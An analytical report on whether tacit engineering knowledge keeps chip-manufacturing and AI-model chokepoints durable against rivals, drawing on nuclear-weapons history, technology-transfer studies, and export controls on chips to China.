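# Does tacit engineering knowledge make compute and model chokepoints durable?

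## Tacit knowledge and the chokepoints it is said to protect

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can write down, well enough for a stranger to use. Making advanced computer chips depends on it. Training the most capable AI models does too, though people dispute how much. The United States and its allies restrict sales to China of the best chips and the machines that make them. How long such controls hold depends partly on how fast a country that cannot buy these things learns to make them. Without the tacit knowledge, a rival may have the money, the published papers and even the machine, and still fail to make a working product.

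*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes an example from Iran's uranium-enrichment programme. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information on how to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet a significant number of their centrifuges destroyed themselves because of a minor detail in how technicians handled the parts during assembly. The engineers worked this out by trial and error, and lost some machines and probably a matter of weeks, not years. Much of the argument about chips and AI models is over which matters more, the damage done by missing tacit knowledge or the speed with which engineers can acquire it.

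Some ambitious proposals for governing AI depend on compute chokepoints being durable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares making AI chips to enriching uranium, since both require intricate processes and large resources, which gives governments something to deny to others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which states would monitor AI chips, and argues that this is feasible largely because chip manufacture is currently so complex and centralised. It describes research as harder to restrict because the relevant know-how is already spread across private companies. If chipmaking know-how spread in the same way, the treaty would be much less feasible.

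### Things people know but cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), who opened *Tacit Knowing* with the remark that there are things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on the parts of a performance while attending to the whole, and that attending to the parts spoils it. A batsman who looks at his bat, for example, misses the ball. An observer can identify some of the parts by studying the movements, which helps in training, but the learner must still discover how to put them together. Polanyi thought intellectual skills worked the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until she has learnt to apply it at the bedside.

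The idea of tacit knowledge had a political point from the start. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi was arguing against state planning of science, and held that such knowledge was too personal for a state to possess. People who expect know-how to protect a chokepoint make a related claim about rival states.

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, writing with Graham Spinardi, gives definitions that are more useful for policy. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions in words or symbols, which people can store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put fully into that form, and "perhaps" nobody can. Because of the "perhaps", the definition covers both a trick that an engineer never bothered to mention and a skill that no engineer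 could describe, though one conversation is enough to pass on the trick.

The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what the body can do and its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, as the rules of a language do, and a person picks it up by living or working among those who have it.

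In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins writes that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unstated because someone is keeping a secret or because an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to be told. The Iranian assembly problem looks like an example, since one written sentence would have prevented it. Collins believes that science can in principle spell out somatic knowledge too, and that only collective knowledge resists explanation as far as anyone can now foresee. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over many of the baker's movements, but only a member of the community can judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

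Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge feel the same to the person trying to learn, and they mostly occur together, which makes it hard to estimate how long a barrier will last. A rival can remove a relational barrier by hiring one engineer who will share what they know, or by stealing one notebook. Somatic skill requires practice or a machine that does the manual work. If the knowledge is collective, the rival probably has to bring over a working team or develop one.

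Tacit knowledge can also become explicit over time. Dennis describes the early years of PCR, a method of copying DNA, when each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built the skill into standard equipment, and a laboratory today needs only someone trained on the machine. This process, called codification, can weaken a chokepoint because the know-how can spread abroad without an expert, or strengthen it because whoever sells the machine can refuse to sell it. Economists have often used these terms carelessly, and *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" meant to make them more precise.

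### How researchers detect what nobody wrote down

Researchers cannot measure tacit knowledge directly, so they infer it, sometimes by studying experts at work and finding that they use judgment they cannot state as rules. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American nuclear weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he could not. Experts have reasons to call themselves irreplaceable, which weakens this kind of testimony. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some interviewees wanted to keep nuclear testing legal and gained from saying that written knowledge was not enough. They respond that the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to favour explicit rules, did not claim that rules were enough either.

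The other way is to look at copying. If a competent team has the documents and still struggles, the documents must lack something it needs. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an American official on Pakistan, which reportedly received a proven bomb design from China and still needed several years to copy it. The official compared the design to a recipe, which does not guarantee that a cook's first cake will come out right.

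Copying fails for many reasons, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this about their own evidence. Nearly every country that built a bomb also had to produce the nuclear material for it, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Urgency, budgets and equipment also differed between programmes. Some of what the copiers lacked may have been explicit knowledge from another field, such as metallurgy. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the record cannot support any statement of the form "it takes so many years".

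The same caution applies even more strongly to chips. If a Chinese firm takes ten years to match a foreign machine, it may have lacked people with the right experience. It may equally have lacked a supplier of precision parts, or customers, because local fabs could buy a better machine from abroad. Export controls make the cause harder to identify, because they cut off tools but also create demand for local substitutes by removing foreign competitors. Quick success does not prove that tacit knowledge was unimportant either, since the firm may have hired people who had it or brought it over from a neighbouring industry.

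A cleaner test would hold written knowledge constant and vary only experience. The blog post *Measuring Tacit Knowledge* (2016) describes an attempt at this by the economist David Chan, who compared pairs of trainee doctors with similar formal knowledge but different amounts of practice. Hospitals assign trainees to roles by experience rather than ability, which helps separate the two. Even so, the post expresses unease that Chan measured results by how much the doctors spent. No one has a matched pair of lithography companies to compare, so most evidence on chipmaking is weaker.

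### From lithography machine to model weights

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can deny it to others. The term also appears in the Chinese debate. According to Defense One's 2024 overview *China's chip chokepoints*, the state newspaper *S&T Daily* listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies in 2018, eight of them related to designing and making advanced chips.

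The chain begins with design, in which engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. Defense One reported that three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, had 90 percent of the Chinese market for this software. Other firms purify silicon, grow it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. At the chip factory, or fab, workers coat each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical whose most advanced grades come mainly from Japan. A lithography machine then projects light through a patterned plate onto the wafer to print the outlines of the circuits. The fab etches the pattern, adds material and repeats the process for each layer, then cuts the wafer into chips.

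Printing the finest chip patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML has developed commercial EUV machines (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). Each machine requires more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. China has an EUV prototype, but it had produced no chips by August 2026 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). An October article by Jo (2026) was headlined *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

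Contract chipmaking is concentrated too. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, had a record 72.5 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung followed with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4 percent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These shares combine old and new kinds of chip, so they probably understate TSMC's hold on the newest nodes, where orders for AI chips keep its production lines full. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company has become more open about the bargaining power its technical lead and scale bring. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has no fab and depends on TSMC.

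Everything described so far is part of the compute chokepoint. ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and a few Japanese and American suppliers control it commercially, and their governments can use it as a policy tool by refusing export licences.

The next step is the training run. An AI developer links many thousands of chips in data centres and uses them for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model performs well. The model chokepoint is at this step. Its main holders in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind.

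The model chokepoint has two parts, the weights and the know-how of training. The weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without understanding how it was trained. For the purposes of theft, the weights are therefore explicit knowledge, even though no person can read them. The know-how is spread over research staff, internal code and unpublished results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers what would happen if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, and concludes that outsiders would be left with what they could learn from open work, "perhaps several months behind the frontier". That lead is short compared with the lead in lithography. A thief who takes only the weights gets one model and must still learn to train its successor.

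### Durability as delay

Few people claim that missing know-how stops a determined state for good. Dennis, writing about nuclear programmes, calls it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without experienced people fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, which gives other governments time to act. In this report, durability means how long a chokepoint keeps delaying a determined rival. It is measured by the lag between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it.

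How useful a lag is depends on the government's aim. Suppose a follower stays exactly five years behind. A government that wants to deny the follower a particular capability permanently (a fixed threshold) has failed after five years. One that only wants to keep its own side ahead at the frontier (a moving threshold) succeeds for as long as the five-year lag lasts. The length of a lag also doesn't show its cause. A five-year lag might consist of four years of waiting for parts and money and one year of learning, and only the year of learning is due to tacit knowledge.

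There are two views on how large that share is. On one view, know-how is the strongest barrier, because a rival can smuggle a chip or copy a drawing but cannot ship or steal the experience of several thousand people across a network of suppliers. Early builders of cyclotrons, the first powerful atom-smashers, often needed help from someone from the inventor's laboratory, even though many papers had been published. Judging by ASML's decades of work, Low and colleagues expect China to produce immersion DUV machines, the best of the older technology, on a commercial scale in the mid 2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s.

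The opposing view is that know-how protects chokepoints only temporarily, and for less time each year. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that contracts and trade-secret law may protect particular facts but do not stop researchers from taking their expertise to new jobs, and that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China. It also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls hindered innovation; the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. That last finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a firm that must reinvent what it used to buy would also probably spend more on research, and a firm can file a patent without having a working production line.

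*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds the precedent of American controls on strong encryption. These failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. The parallel is good for model weights and published algorithms, which cost almost nothing to copy, but poor for a fab.

Both camps can cite news from the summer of 2026. In late July, about six weeks after Low and colleagues published their forecast, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that a Shanghai company had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, for delivery to major Chinese chipmakers within the year. James put the planned output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. That is far below the commercial scale the forecast concerned. But if experience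 matters as much as the first camp believes, the five machines are more important than their number suggests, because Chinese engineers can now gain that experience on domestic equipment.

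## What it takes to move know-how between organisations

Companies often move technology abroad deliberately, for example by building a second factory or licensing a process to a foreign partner. New instruments spread between laboratories in a similar way. Studies of both show which parts of the transfer are hard. In most of the cases studied, the people with the know-how were willing to share at least some of it. A country under export controls gets less help, so it should expect more difficulty with the same money and skill.

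### What documents leave out

A transfer usually begins with documents. Patents are the most public kind, because inventors must disclose their inventions to get one. Lee (2023), in *An Organizational Theory of International Technology Transfer*, argues that this disclosure is often inadequate. Moderna and Pfizer had patents on their mRNA COVID-19 vaccines throughout the world, yet they maintained that other manufacturers could not make the vaccines in industrial quantities even if governments stopped enforcing the patents. The companies had an obvious interest in this view, but Lee accepts that patents omit tacit knowledge and trade secrets that a manufacturer needs. A thief can copy a trade secret because it may be fully written down in a company's files, whereas tacit knowledge is not.

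The classic study of copying from documents is Collins (1974), *The TEA Set*, which traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968 and announced in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed their members in depth. He later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

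Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

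In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one of the reasons. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold a heavy electrical component close to the top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the component on the bench, which made the connecting wire too long for the laser to work. A sentence in the published articles could have prevented this, but the builders did not understand that the length of the wire mattered.

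Some of the gaps were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove the work was done but never enough to let anyone else do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The study therefore shows that the explanations available did not transfer the know-how, but fuller ones might have. Collins also points out that he had picked a new, experimental field in which tacit knowledge was unusually easy to see. He allows that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, since a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

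### What visits and hired people add

Visits to laboratories with working lasers helped, but one was often not enough. The laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers, so they could not tell a visitor everything that mattered, and some of what they passed on was misleading. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found machining to that precision impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of their lasers worked. Collins estimates that a conversation between the two British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000, but the universities saw one another as competitors.

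The delay can be much longer when the groups have little contact. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact method was too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group succeeded after its members visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team came to Glasgow. Trust mattered as well as technique, so the twenty-year delay doesn't measure only how hard the skill was to learn.

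Hiring someone who has done the work is more reliable than visiting. Dennis recounts that cyclotrons spread largely through the students of their inventor, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure the project succeeded. Someone with that experience can notice mistakes they would never have thought to warn about in a letter. However, Dennis doesn't count attempts with and without such a person, so the case doesn't show how much time a hire saved.

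Companies pass on know-how in the same way when their staff work side by side. China has required foreign companies to form joint ventures with Chinese firms to enter some of its markets. Lee argues that daily contact in these ventures transfers both tacit knowledge and trade secrets, even where the foreign company holds patents meant to limit copying. Eden, Levitas and Martinez add in *The Production, Transfer and Spillover of Technology* that foreign companies train local employees, who may later join or start a competitor. Companies keep the technology that is hardest to teach inside subsidiaries they wholly own. They may do this to prevent leaks, but it is also the cheapest way to teach the technology.

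### What the receiver must already know

How much someone learns from a visit can depend on their earlier experience. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory looked at another group's laser and saw that its success depended on an electrical property of the transformer that people then thought was insignificant. He told Collins that he had seen this only because of his earlier experience.

*"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Information may be sticky because it is tacit, because the job requires a great deal of it, because the owner charges for it or because the receiver lacks the background to understand it. The same manual can therefore be easy to use in one company and nearly useless in another. Von Hippel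 cites research by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who called a firm's ability to use outside knowledge its "absorptive capacity" and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows, including what it has learned from its own research.

Secrecy and rivalry complicate most evidence on moving know-how between organisations. Gabriel Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996) reduced the problem by studying transfers within companies. It used 271 questionnaire responses about 122 attempts to move a successful practice from one part of a company to another, in eight companies. Three barriers mattered most: the receiving unit's limited ability to absorb and apply new knowledge, uncertainty about why the practice worked, and a difficult relationship between the two units. They mattered more than the usual explanation, motivation, such as one unit hoarding its methods or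 another refusing to adopt ideas from elsewhere. These are the participants' own judgments, and a unit that failed may prefer some explanations to others. Still, common ownership and a shared interest in success did not make the know-how easy to move.

Because prior skill matters, even a failed attempt to get around a chokepoint helps with later attempts. Engineers who spend three years failing to copy a machine will understand much more of what they see in the next one.

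### What the receiver learns on site

Some of the necessary knowledge does not exist until the receiver starts work. Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, studied two new machines that a computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories, one to inspect dots of solder on circuit boards and one to place components on the dots. Users reported 27 problems that needed repair and whose causes engineers later found. Of these problems, 22 had surprised both the users and the developers.

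In one case the placing machine used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory, and engineers discovered that it failed on light yellow boards. The sample boards the factory had sent the developers happened to be green. The factory staff knew that the colour varied but didn't know it mattered, and the developers had no reason to ask about it.

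For 15 of the 22 surprises, information that could have prevented the problem already existed in the factory when the machine was designed. In ten of those cases, the designers had the information but did not see its relevance. For the other seven surprises, the information appeared only after the machine was installed, usually because users had found new ways of working with it. More thorough documents would not have helped much with either kind of surprise. An engineer would have had to check every property of every board against a design that was still changing.

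Both machines came from the same company as the factories that used them, so the developers could visit and make repairs. A fab that obtains a machine without its maker's support must diagnose problems alone. Repeated practice of this kind also partly explains learning curves, the fall in cost as a factory produces more, which are important in chipmaking.

### The cost of a cooperative transfer

In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, the economist David Teece (1977) measured what it cost companies to move manufacturing technology between countries in 26 projects. He counted the cost of passing on and absorbing methods of organisation, quality control and production, but left out the knowledge contained in the machines, blueprints and specifications themselves. These transfer costs averaged 19 percent of total project costs and ranged from 2 to 59 percent.

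Teece found that a company paid less to transfer a technology it had transferred before. Eden and colleagues likewise conclude that the cost of providing tacit knowledge falls with repetition, as the supplier learns how to teach it.

The average of 19 percent is best read as the price of know-how when its owner wants to sell. At that price, know-how seems to add substantially to the cost of a project without preventing it. But both sides cooperated fully in these projects, and companies presumably did not begin transfers that they expected to be hopeless. The average therefore gives no upper limit on what a rival would pay to rediscover the same things alone.

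It also measures money, whereas a chokepoint's durability is measured in time. Teece's companion paper, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), used data on twenty international projects to estimate how much more companies paid to finish sooner. The extra cost of a given saving in time was higher for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet commercialised. A government can therefore pay to speed up a transfer somewhat, but saving time costs most with the newest technology.

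### How the barrier falls

A skill can become a product, as happened with PCR, a method of copying DNA that once relied on "golden hands". PCR repeatedly heats and cools a sample. Early users moved tubes by hand between baths at different temperatures and added fresh enzyme as they went. Manufacturers then sold machines that ran the temperature cycle automatically, along with an enzyme that survived the heat. According to Dennis, particle accelerators followed a similar path, and companies can now buy one for industrial use without hiring someone who trained under an expert.

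Codification costs money, so owners choose what to codify. In von Hippel's example, customers who wanted a custom chip used to describe it to a manufacturer, which designed the chip, built an expensive prototype and sent it to them for testing, often several times. Manufacturers later put their knowledge of what their factories could produce into design software, so customers could design and test chips themselves. The investment made sense because every customer needed the same information about the factory. Von Hippel argues that the reward for making information easy to transfer is a hundred times greater when a hundred customers need it than when one does.

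Customers learned from the software which designs the factory could make, but not how to run a factory. A supplier has good reason to codify how to use its product but little reason to codify how to build it, so decades of commercial codification can leave a chokepoint almost intact. A supplier may still write down a good deal internally to train staff or open new plants, but this carries a risk. Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, points out that codified knowledge is easier to send and to steal, while transferring tacit knowledge usually requires a demonstration by someone who has it.

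### Whether complexity raises the barrier

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that weapons know-how has become harder to move between countries, making it harder for followers to catch up. In their account, Imperial Germany could match British battleships before the First World War because the technology was simple enough for a strong industrial country to apply skills it already had. Modern weapons have far more components, which must work together under extreme conditions, and a small change to one part can cause another to fail. Solving these problems requires experience spread across large organisations, so a rival cannot get it from a single defector or stolen file. The Gillis' main modern case was China's J-20 fighter, which they judged inferior to the American F-22 despite China's extensive cyber espionage.

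Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged the argument in the same journal later in 2019, and the Gillis replied. There are good reasons to doubt that the argument holds as a general rule. A battleship and a stealth fighter differ in much besides complexity, including how hard the leader tried to keep them secret. Complexity also burdens the leader, because a follower has more time to close the gap if each new generation takes longer to develop. A rival may also avoid the contest, for instance by building missiles to attack airfields instead of matching the aircraft. And users of a complex product do not always have to deal with its complexity, as laboratories found when they bought PCR machines.

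The argument is more convincing when a rival has to reproduce the whole product and can't buy standard parts or use an easier substitute. Lithography machines fit that description fairly well, and the Gillis applied their reasoning to ASML in 2026. The argument doesn't apply well to model weights, because a rival can copy the file.

### Where the spread of a technology stalls

Obtaining a technology is only the beginning of using it. Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, divides the process into four stages:

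- *Diffusion*: new users gain access to the technology. Export controls, monitoring, sabotage and better computer security can prevent this.
- *Adoption*: the users put it into production or widespread use. They may fail because they lack tacit knowledge, money, trained people or a suitable industrial base, or because the technology is so complex that errors are hard to diagnose.
- *Integration*: they change their existing systems to make use of it. Bad management, weak motivation and dependence on foreign parts can all hold this up.
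- *Stabilization*: other countries respond to contain or reverse the effects, for example through arms control.

Montgomery tests the scheme on the network run by A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole European centrifuge plans and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even this case, which looks like the easiest possible one for the spread of a technology, was difficult. The plans were incomplete, their owners had already abandoned the design, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped a simpler project of its own in favour of the stolen design. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves. The shared parts also helped intelligence agencies trace the network's customers.

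Montgomery concludes that the spread of these centrifuges slowed proliferation overall. That is a strong claim to base on a comparison between harder and easier designs, and Pakistan did get its bomb. North Korea also fits the claim poorly, because it chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery replies that North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not speed it up, but he accepts that the centrifuges have added to the country's stockpile since. It is safer to conclude that a stolen shortcut can delay a weak programme by years, while a more capable programme can benefit from it.

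### What determines the length of the delay

Five variables recur in these studies, and each suggests something to check about a particular chokepoint:

- **Complexity.** How many parts must work together, and how often does a fault in one appear as a failure somewhere else? Diagnosis takes longer when the symptom is far from the cause.
- **Number of organisations.** A single laboratory could learn to build a TEA laser. ASML depends on thousands of suppliers, many with know-how of their own. None of the measurements by Collins, Teece, Szulanski or von Hippel covers a network of that size, so applying their results to lithography is guesswork.
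- **The receiver's prior skill.** A company that already makes a slightly older version of the product has much less to learn than one starting from nothing.
- **Movement of people.** It matters whether the receiver can hire those who have done the work, and whether it needs one person or a whole team.
- **Degree of codification.** What matters is how much of the know-how for *building* the product is now in manuals, software or equipment that a rival can obtain.

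Nobody has worked out how much each variable matters, and the variables partly substitute for one another. A very skilled receiver may manage without hiring anyone, as the French laser builders perhaps did. A follower can improve its own skill and recruit people, but it can do little about the complexity of the product or the number of suppliers needed to make it, unless it finds a simpler product that will do.

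## Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if weapon designers stopped work and trained no successors, a country that later wanted the bomb would have to invent much of it again. Many people believe instead that the bomb cannot be uninvented, because the knowledge of how to make it will always exist. Nuclear history is the longest record of states trying to get a technology that others want to deny them, and several proposals for governing AI take nuclear nonproliferation as their model.

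### The argument step by step

MacKenzie and Spinardi reason as follows:

1. Designing and building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics that anyone can look up.
2. People learn this skill by working with those who already have it, and they lose it if they stop practising.
3. If nobody designs or builds weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill dies with the last people who had it.
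4. The surviving documents and hardware would not be enough to restore it. Later engineers would have to develop the skill afresh, and might find this as hard as the original inventors did.

MacKenzie and Spinardi use "uninvention" to mean that a determined country could still reinvent the bomb, but only after a long and costly delay. They accept that textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. They also say the second invention might be easier than the first, because engineers could borrow skills from the nuclear power industry and from conventional weapons, and because a state that wanted only a crude weapon might need less skill than past programmes developed.

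Everyone would also know that a bomb is possible, which was far from obvious in 1940. This kind of knowledge has had visible effects. Many people in France thought only a superpower could build a bomb until Britain tested one in 1952, and two years later the French government committed to building its own.

No nuclear power has given up its weapons and stayed disarmed for two generations, so nobody can test the whole argument directly. Most of the evidence is about whether bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge. It comes from the wartime project that built the first bomb, designers' accounts of their work, and countries that built the bomb later.

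### From physics to a working weapon

In 1942 several leading physicists thought that designing the bomb would be the easy part. Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought putting a bomb together would be simple once the plutonium was available. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the site had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the growth to engineering work that the physicists had expected to be straightforward.

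Published physics was not enough to build a bomb. But this is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because in 1943 nobody had the missing knowledge, written or unwritten. Later programmes are a better test because by then the knowledge existed and some of it was written down.

### The judgment of a few dozen people

By the late 1980s, American designers used powerful computers and programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi in interviews that even these programs left out important physics. A prediction within 25 percent of the energy measured in a test counted as "pretty good". Designers compensated with judgment, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter.

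Designers learned this judgment from senior colleagues, in what amounted to an apprenticeship. A new designer who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the number at about seventy. Either way, a few retirements could remove a noticeable share of the country's experience.

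Designers also relied on each other's judgment. No design went into production until other designers had reviewed it intensively, and younger staff took their results to colleagues who had seen many tests. A foreign programme that hired one of these skilled designers would still have lacked the colleagues who caught that designer's mistakes.

Besides the designers' interest in continued testing, the interviews are limited because nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, which small errors could ruin. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that simpler weapons leave more room for error, so a new nuclear state may need less judgment than these designers did.

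### Countries that started from someone else's design

The Soviet Union had very good documents to work from. In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists were already working on their own design but decided copying the American one was safer.

Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people. An official questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Fuchs's information gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once, but Khariton later recalled that they still had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Engineering was the hardest part, and in 1948 the government brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to run it.

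The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Missing know-how was only part of the reason. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war also took a massive effort.

As well as documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could avoid repeating the American work. Fuchs, who was still spying for the Soviet Union, contributed a good deal of it. But the British scientists had not worked in every division of the laboratory, and they knew what the finished bomb should be like without knowing how to make each part. In 1944 planners expected the whole British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 it had more than 5,000,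 including over 1,000 working on weapons.

British engineers also changed the American design on purpose, because they thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb. Other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Some of the five-year delay was therefore due to choice and bureaucracy.

The chronology that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled allows a rough comparison:

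| Country | Start of programme | First test | Help from people who had built a bomb | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

Every follower took longer than the United States to develop nuclear weapons, as one would expect if each had to learn much of the work for itself. But the differences in how long followers took do not match how much help they received. Britain had experienced people and a design to copy, yet took as long as France, which had neither. Differences in budgets and urgency could easily have hidden the benefit of experienced staff.

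MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge some evidence against their view. As far as they could establish, every foreign programme succeeded with its first test. These countries had to relearn a great deal, but they learned enough from calculation and experiments on components before that test.

The Livermore laboratory in California had a worse start despite having much more help. The US government founded it in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, and its staff could read the documents from Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

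Dennis treats Livermore as an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon from explicit knowledge alone. The example is less clear than that, because Livermore's designers deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, and a bad relationship between the laboratories made it harder to ask for advice. Their failures show that documents about one design did not equip newcomers to create a different one, but not that Livermore would have failed to copy an existing weapon.

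Experience with atomic bombs seemed to make hydrogen bombs easier to develop. Four countries followed the United States from atomic bombs to the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and three of them made the transition faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less for hydrogen bombs. Alternatively, it may have mattered just as much, but the teams had acquired it by then.

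### Losing a skill and getting it back

A country can lose know-how even if it never disarms. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a ban on nuclear testing might lead to accidental uninvention, as designers who had seen their predictions fail were replaced by designers who had not.

They found an early warning in the voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958 and lasted about three years. Interviewees remembered laboratory staff coming to trust their computer programs more during the pause, especially after some senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, one test showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons. The staff had lost some of their ability to tell when they were wrong, and could not have discovered this without a test.

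The best-known case of lost production know-how is Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some American warheads. The United States stopped making Fogbank around 1989 and struggled to produce more in the 2000s, when it needed the material to refurbish an old type of warhead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished warhead was about a year late.

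Los Alamos later also explained that the original material had depended on a feature of the process that its first makers did not know was important. Better records might not have included it, and a retired worker might not have thought to mention it. Von Hippel and Tyre found something similar in the computer factory whose staff had never mentioned the colour of their circuit boards.

Fogbank shows that the owner of a technology can lose part of it within twenty years. But the agency had lost records as well as people, so the case doesn't involve tacit knowledge alone. The engineers also recovered the ability to make Fogbank in a few years, with help from the rest of the weapons complex, which was still in place. After two generations without any weapons work, engineers would have far less to build on.

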